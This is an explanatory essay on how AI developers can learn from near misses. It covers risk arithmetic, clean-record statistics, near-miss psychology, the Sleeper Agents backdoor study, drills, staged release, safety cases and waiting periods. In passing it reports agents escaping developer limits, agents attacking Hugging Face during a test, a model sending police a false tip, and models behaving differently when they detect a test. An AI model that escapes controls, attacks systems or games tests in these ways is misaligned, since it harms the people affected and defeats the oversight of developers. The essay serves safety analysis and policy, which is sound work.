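Suppose that agents escape from a developer's limits three times in a year, and that experts put the chance of each escape leading to a disaster at 2%, 5% and 10%. If the escapes are independent, the chance that at least one became the disaster is:

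1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.16

The chance of a disaster that year was about one in six, even though none happened. The developer can also use the scores to decide where to start. A new barrier that cut the chance of disaster in the third escape from 10% to 1% would have lowered the year's total to about 8%.

The three chances are invented, and nobody can yet estimate the real ones with confidence. The total would be about 6% if the experts' figures were all three times too high, and 44% if they were all three times too low. A developer might carry on working at 6% but stop everything at 44%.

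The NRC's analysts can estimate how often a diesel generator fails to start because plants have tested and used such generators for decades. AI developers have no comparable records of how often monitors miss an escape or staff respond too late. They also don't know all the routes from an escape to a disaster, so their estimates could leave out the most likely one. And unlike a generator, an agent may search for ways around the safeguards.

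Developers can measure some of the steps. Anthropic measured one by re-running the model that had stopped attacking a real company, though only in one setting. Developers could use unannounced drills to measure another, such as how often on-call staff halt a run within 30 minutes.

Until developers have more of these figures, they could rank events by how many independent barriers remained. An escape that two remaining barriers would have contained is less worrying than one that ended by luck. The attack on Hugging Face may have ended by luck, since many of the agents stopped on 12 July for reasons that METR could not establish.

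### What a clean record proves

Many tests end without any failure to score. Suppose that each trial has the same chance p of failing, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

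After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per trial is about 1%. You can estimate this bound by dividing three by the number of trials.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but a clean record alone cannot show that. Before Challenger, NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing one, which gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of losing a shuttle per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that managers put that chance at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights were consistent with both figures.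 Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%.

The calculation also requires the trials to be comparable with one another and with later use. Challenger's last launch was not comparable with the earlier ones because it took place in much colder weather. AI developers can violate this condition in several ways.

- **The model changes.** If a developer tests one version 150 times, updates it and runs another 150 tests, it has only 150 trials of the version it plans to release. The bound is then 2%, unless the developer can show that the update made no difference.
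- **The use changes.** An agent that has answered 300 customer emails without trouble has provided little evidence about what it would do with access to the company's bank account.
- **The trials repeat one another.** Three hundred runs of nearly the same task may provide little more evidence than a few runs.
- **The test misses failures.** If a monitor notices only half of them, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%.

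If a model detects a test and behaves differently, its test runs don't represent real use, however many there are. Even with a perfect test, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, and would probably have replaced the model before finishing.

### Why near misses reassure people

Near misses contain more information than trials in which nothing goes wrong, but people often draw the wrong lesson from them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive it when a storm threatened. Everyone saw data on how often the rover failed, but participants who also read about earlier near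 misses were more willing to drive than those who didn't.

The participants already had the failure data, so the extra paragraph should have made little difference, although coming through a storm safely can be weak evidence that storms are less dangerous than they seem. Dillon and Tinsley attribute the bolder choices to a drop in the risk people felt, which they distinguish from the risk people could calculate.

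Later experiments by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes their finding that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The experiments found this pattern in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

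People seem to find it more natural to treat a near miss as reassurance than as a warning. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, warns that almost no one else routinely sees near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. Experience in aviation suggests another obstacle. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), data from 1990 to 2007 show that airlines learned from near misses in a recognised category only if people knew that the category had already caused accidents.

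Many AI near misses would meet neither condition. Before 2026, few developers would have had a category for agents that set up a message board, and no accident had made this behavior look dangerous. A regulator can help by naming new categories early, as the US agencies did with control incidents, and by describing how each could lead to serious harm.

The wording of a report can also help readers see the danger in a near miss. "The sandbox blocked the agent" sounds like a success, while "The agent tried three ways out, and only an untested setting stopped the third" makes the danger clear. Writers should use the second kind of wording only when it is accurate, because staff will stop paying attention if every blocked connection sounds like a narrow escape.

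### Do survivors underestimate fatal risks?

Some disasters leave nobody to record them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the past look safer than it was. "Anthropic" here refers to the conditions observers need to exist, not to the AI company. The paper is mainly about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions.

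If 1,000 worlds each had a 50% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone 90% of the time, about 500 would avoid it, 50 would go through it and survive, and 450 would have nobody left. Only 50 of the 550 worlds that still had people, or 9%, would have a catastrophe in their past. Historians who pooled the records of those 550 worlds would estimate the risk at 9%, although it was really 50%. The underestimate would be larger for a deadlier catastrophe.

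The main objection is that survival is evidence about the risk. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias what we should conclude from the past. Suppose our world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 50% chance of extinction, or safe, with a 1% chance. Out of 1,000 worlds of each kind, 500 dangerous ones and 990 safe ones survive. Survivors should therefore put the chance that they live in a dangerous world at 500 ÷ 1,490, or about 34%. Someone who ignored their survival, on the grounds that they had to be alive to ask the question, would stay at 50%.

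Philosophers often illustrate this with a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed their own death, but still has good reason to suspect that the squad missed on purpose.

The objection seems sound, but it gives little reason to relax about AI, because surviving a few years of advanced AI is weak evidence of safety even when counted in full. A more ordinary bias in the records of AI incidents probably matters more. These records leave out incidents that nobody noticed or that companies kept quiet, and a company that goes bankrupt may stop reporting incidents altogether.

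### Rehearsing the failure

Developers can create some of the evidence themselves instead of waiting for near misses. Drills are the cheapest way to do this. They show how staff would respond to an imagined failure, which matches March and colleagues' second strategy. But the people who write drills tend to base them on the last incident. A developer can learn more from a drill if an outsider writes the scenario and gives staff only partial information, which is all the people on call on 27 June had, though the drill still won't test the model.

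Researchers can learn about a more powerful model by deliberately producing a dangerous behaviour in a weaker one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Developers learned, without anyone being harmed, that their usual remedy might not work. But the researchers had trained the behaviour in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would develop by itself.

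A test model can also be too weak to be informative. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that studying the dangers of 2023's models had felt like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. The ideal test model is strong enough to show the problem but too weak to do serious harm. Developers can easily misjudge a model's strength, as OpenAI did when it underestimated the one in its July evaluation.

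In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users, looks for problems, and then expands access. Suppose an agent causes harm once in every 1,000 uses. The developer has a 26% chance of seeing a failure in a first stage of 300 uses, and a 95% chance in a second stage of 3,000, so it would probably discover the problem after a few failures. If it released the agent to everyone at once, the agent could fail 1,000 times in the first million uses.

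Staged release works well for failures that are fairly common and recoverable. It is much less useful if the first failure would be catastrophic, if the problem appears only when thousands of agents interact, or if a model behaves well until it has more power. Stages must also last long enough for people to notice what went wrong, and they must begin inside the company, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one of its frontier models.

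### Safety cases

Where learning might come too late, regulators can require a developer to meet a condition before going further, such as producing a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot do serious harm, or that its controls would stop the model if it tried. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, so a lack of evidence counts against release.

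Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something similar for AI. Under their proposal, developers would share limits on capability and prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

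A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had missed the dangers that caused the crash, partly because they had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

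Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this problem to be worse in AI. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, even in theory, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them for approval. Westover fears that companies would continue much as before, with official approval.

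Westover also objects to basing the decision on a single model's deployment, because thieves could steal a company's methods even if it never deployed the model. Waiting for a safety case to fail, he argues, is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, because the brakes may work less well than expected. He concedes that the policy could also hold companies back for too long.

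These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but writing one can still be useful because it forces a developer to state its assumptions so that others can challenge them. If OpenAI had written a case for restarting its evaluation in July, it would have had to explain why its agents would not look for another way out.

### Who should approve?

A developer that approves its own safety case has a conflict of interest. Amodei therefore supports mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal use. *The Frontier Act*, a bill in the US Congress from Rep. Trahan's office, also provides for licensed "independent verification organizations".

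Most of the institutions needed for outside approval do not exist. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of an OpenAI governance proposal, observes that the proposal describes its limits on state laws in far more detail than its thresholds, its measurement methods or the organisations that would carry out assessments. Policymakers would have to create most of these.

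Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, agrees that disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving a regulator the power to block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Requiring approval would at least move the decision away from people with a product to release, but the regulator would need technical staff who could question what developers told it.

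### Amodei's waiting period

A waiting period avoids some of these judgements because it applies even when nobody can prove that a model is dangerous. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes one among five principles for legislation. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

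The proposal addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Companies already use AI for routine parts of this work, such as writing code that filters training data. Amodei thinks it is dangerous to let each model build the next without human intervention or understanding. He believes AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. The wait would stop a company from immediately using each new model to develop the next one.

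Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days as an experiment, rather than the recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it over time. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

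People who want more caution say even 90 days is too short. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, has modelled how much each measure would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These middle estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's delay to training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

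*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would gain about a year, but consider that insufficient. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

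Other critics want fewer rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect large companies from competition. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but that such checks would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had said in September that product liability should discipline AI companies, without a system of approvals.

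The argument about fixed costs is stronger against mandatory audits than against the waiting period, which would cover only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and most small businesses do not build those. Liability can encourage care, but companies pay after a failure, so it offers little protection against a failure that nobody could repair or afford. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough.

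The rule might also be hard to enforce. A company could release a series of small upgrades and argue that none was significantly more capable than the last. It might be unclear whether an engineer who used a new model to fix an ordinary software bug had helped to improve the next model. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal records to check.

The length of the wait matters less for learning than whether problems come to light before it ends. Anthropic took roughly two months to notice that its model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. A 14-day wait would have ended well before Anthropic noticed, and a 60-day wait at about the same time. Even a 90-day wait would be wasted if nobody searched the model's records until the last week. Legislators could therefore add a restart condition that extends the wait until outside evaluators have searched those records for precursors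 and tested the repairs for any they find.
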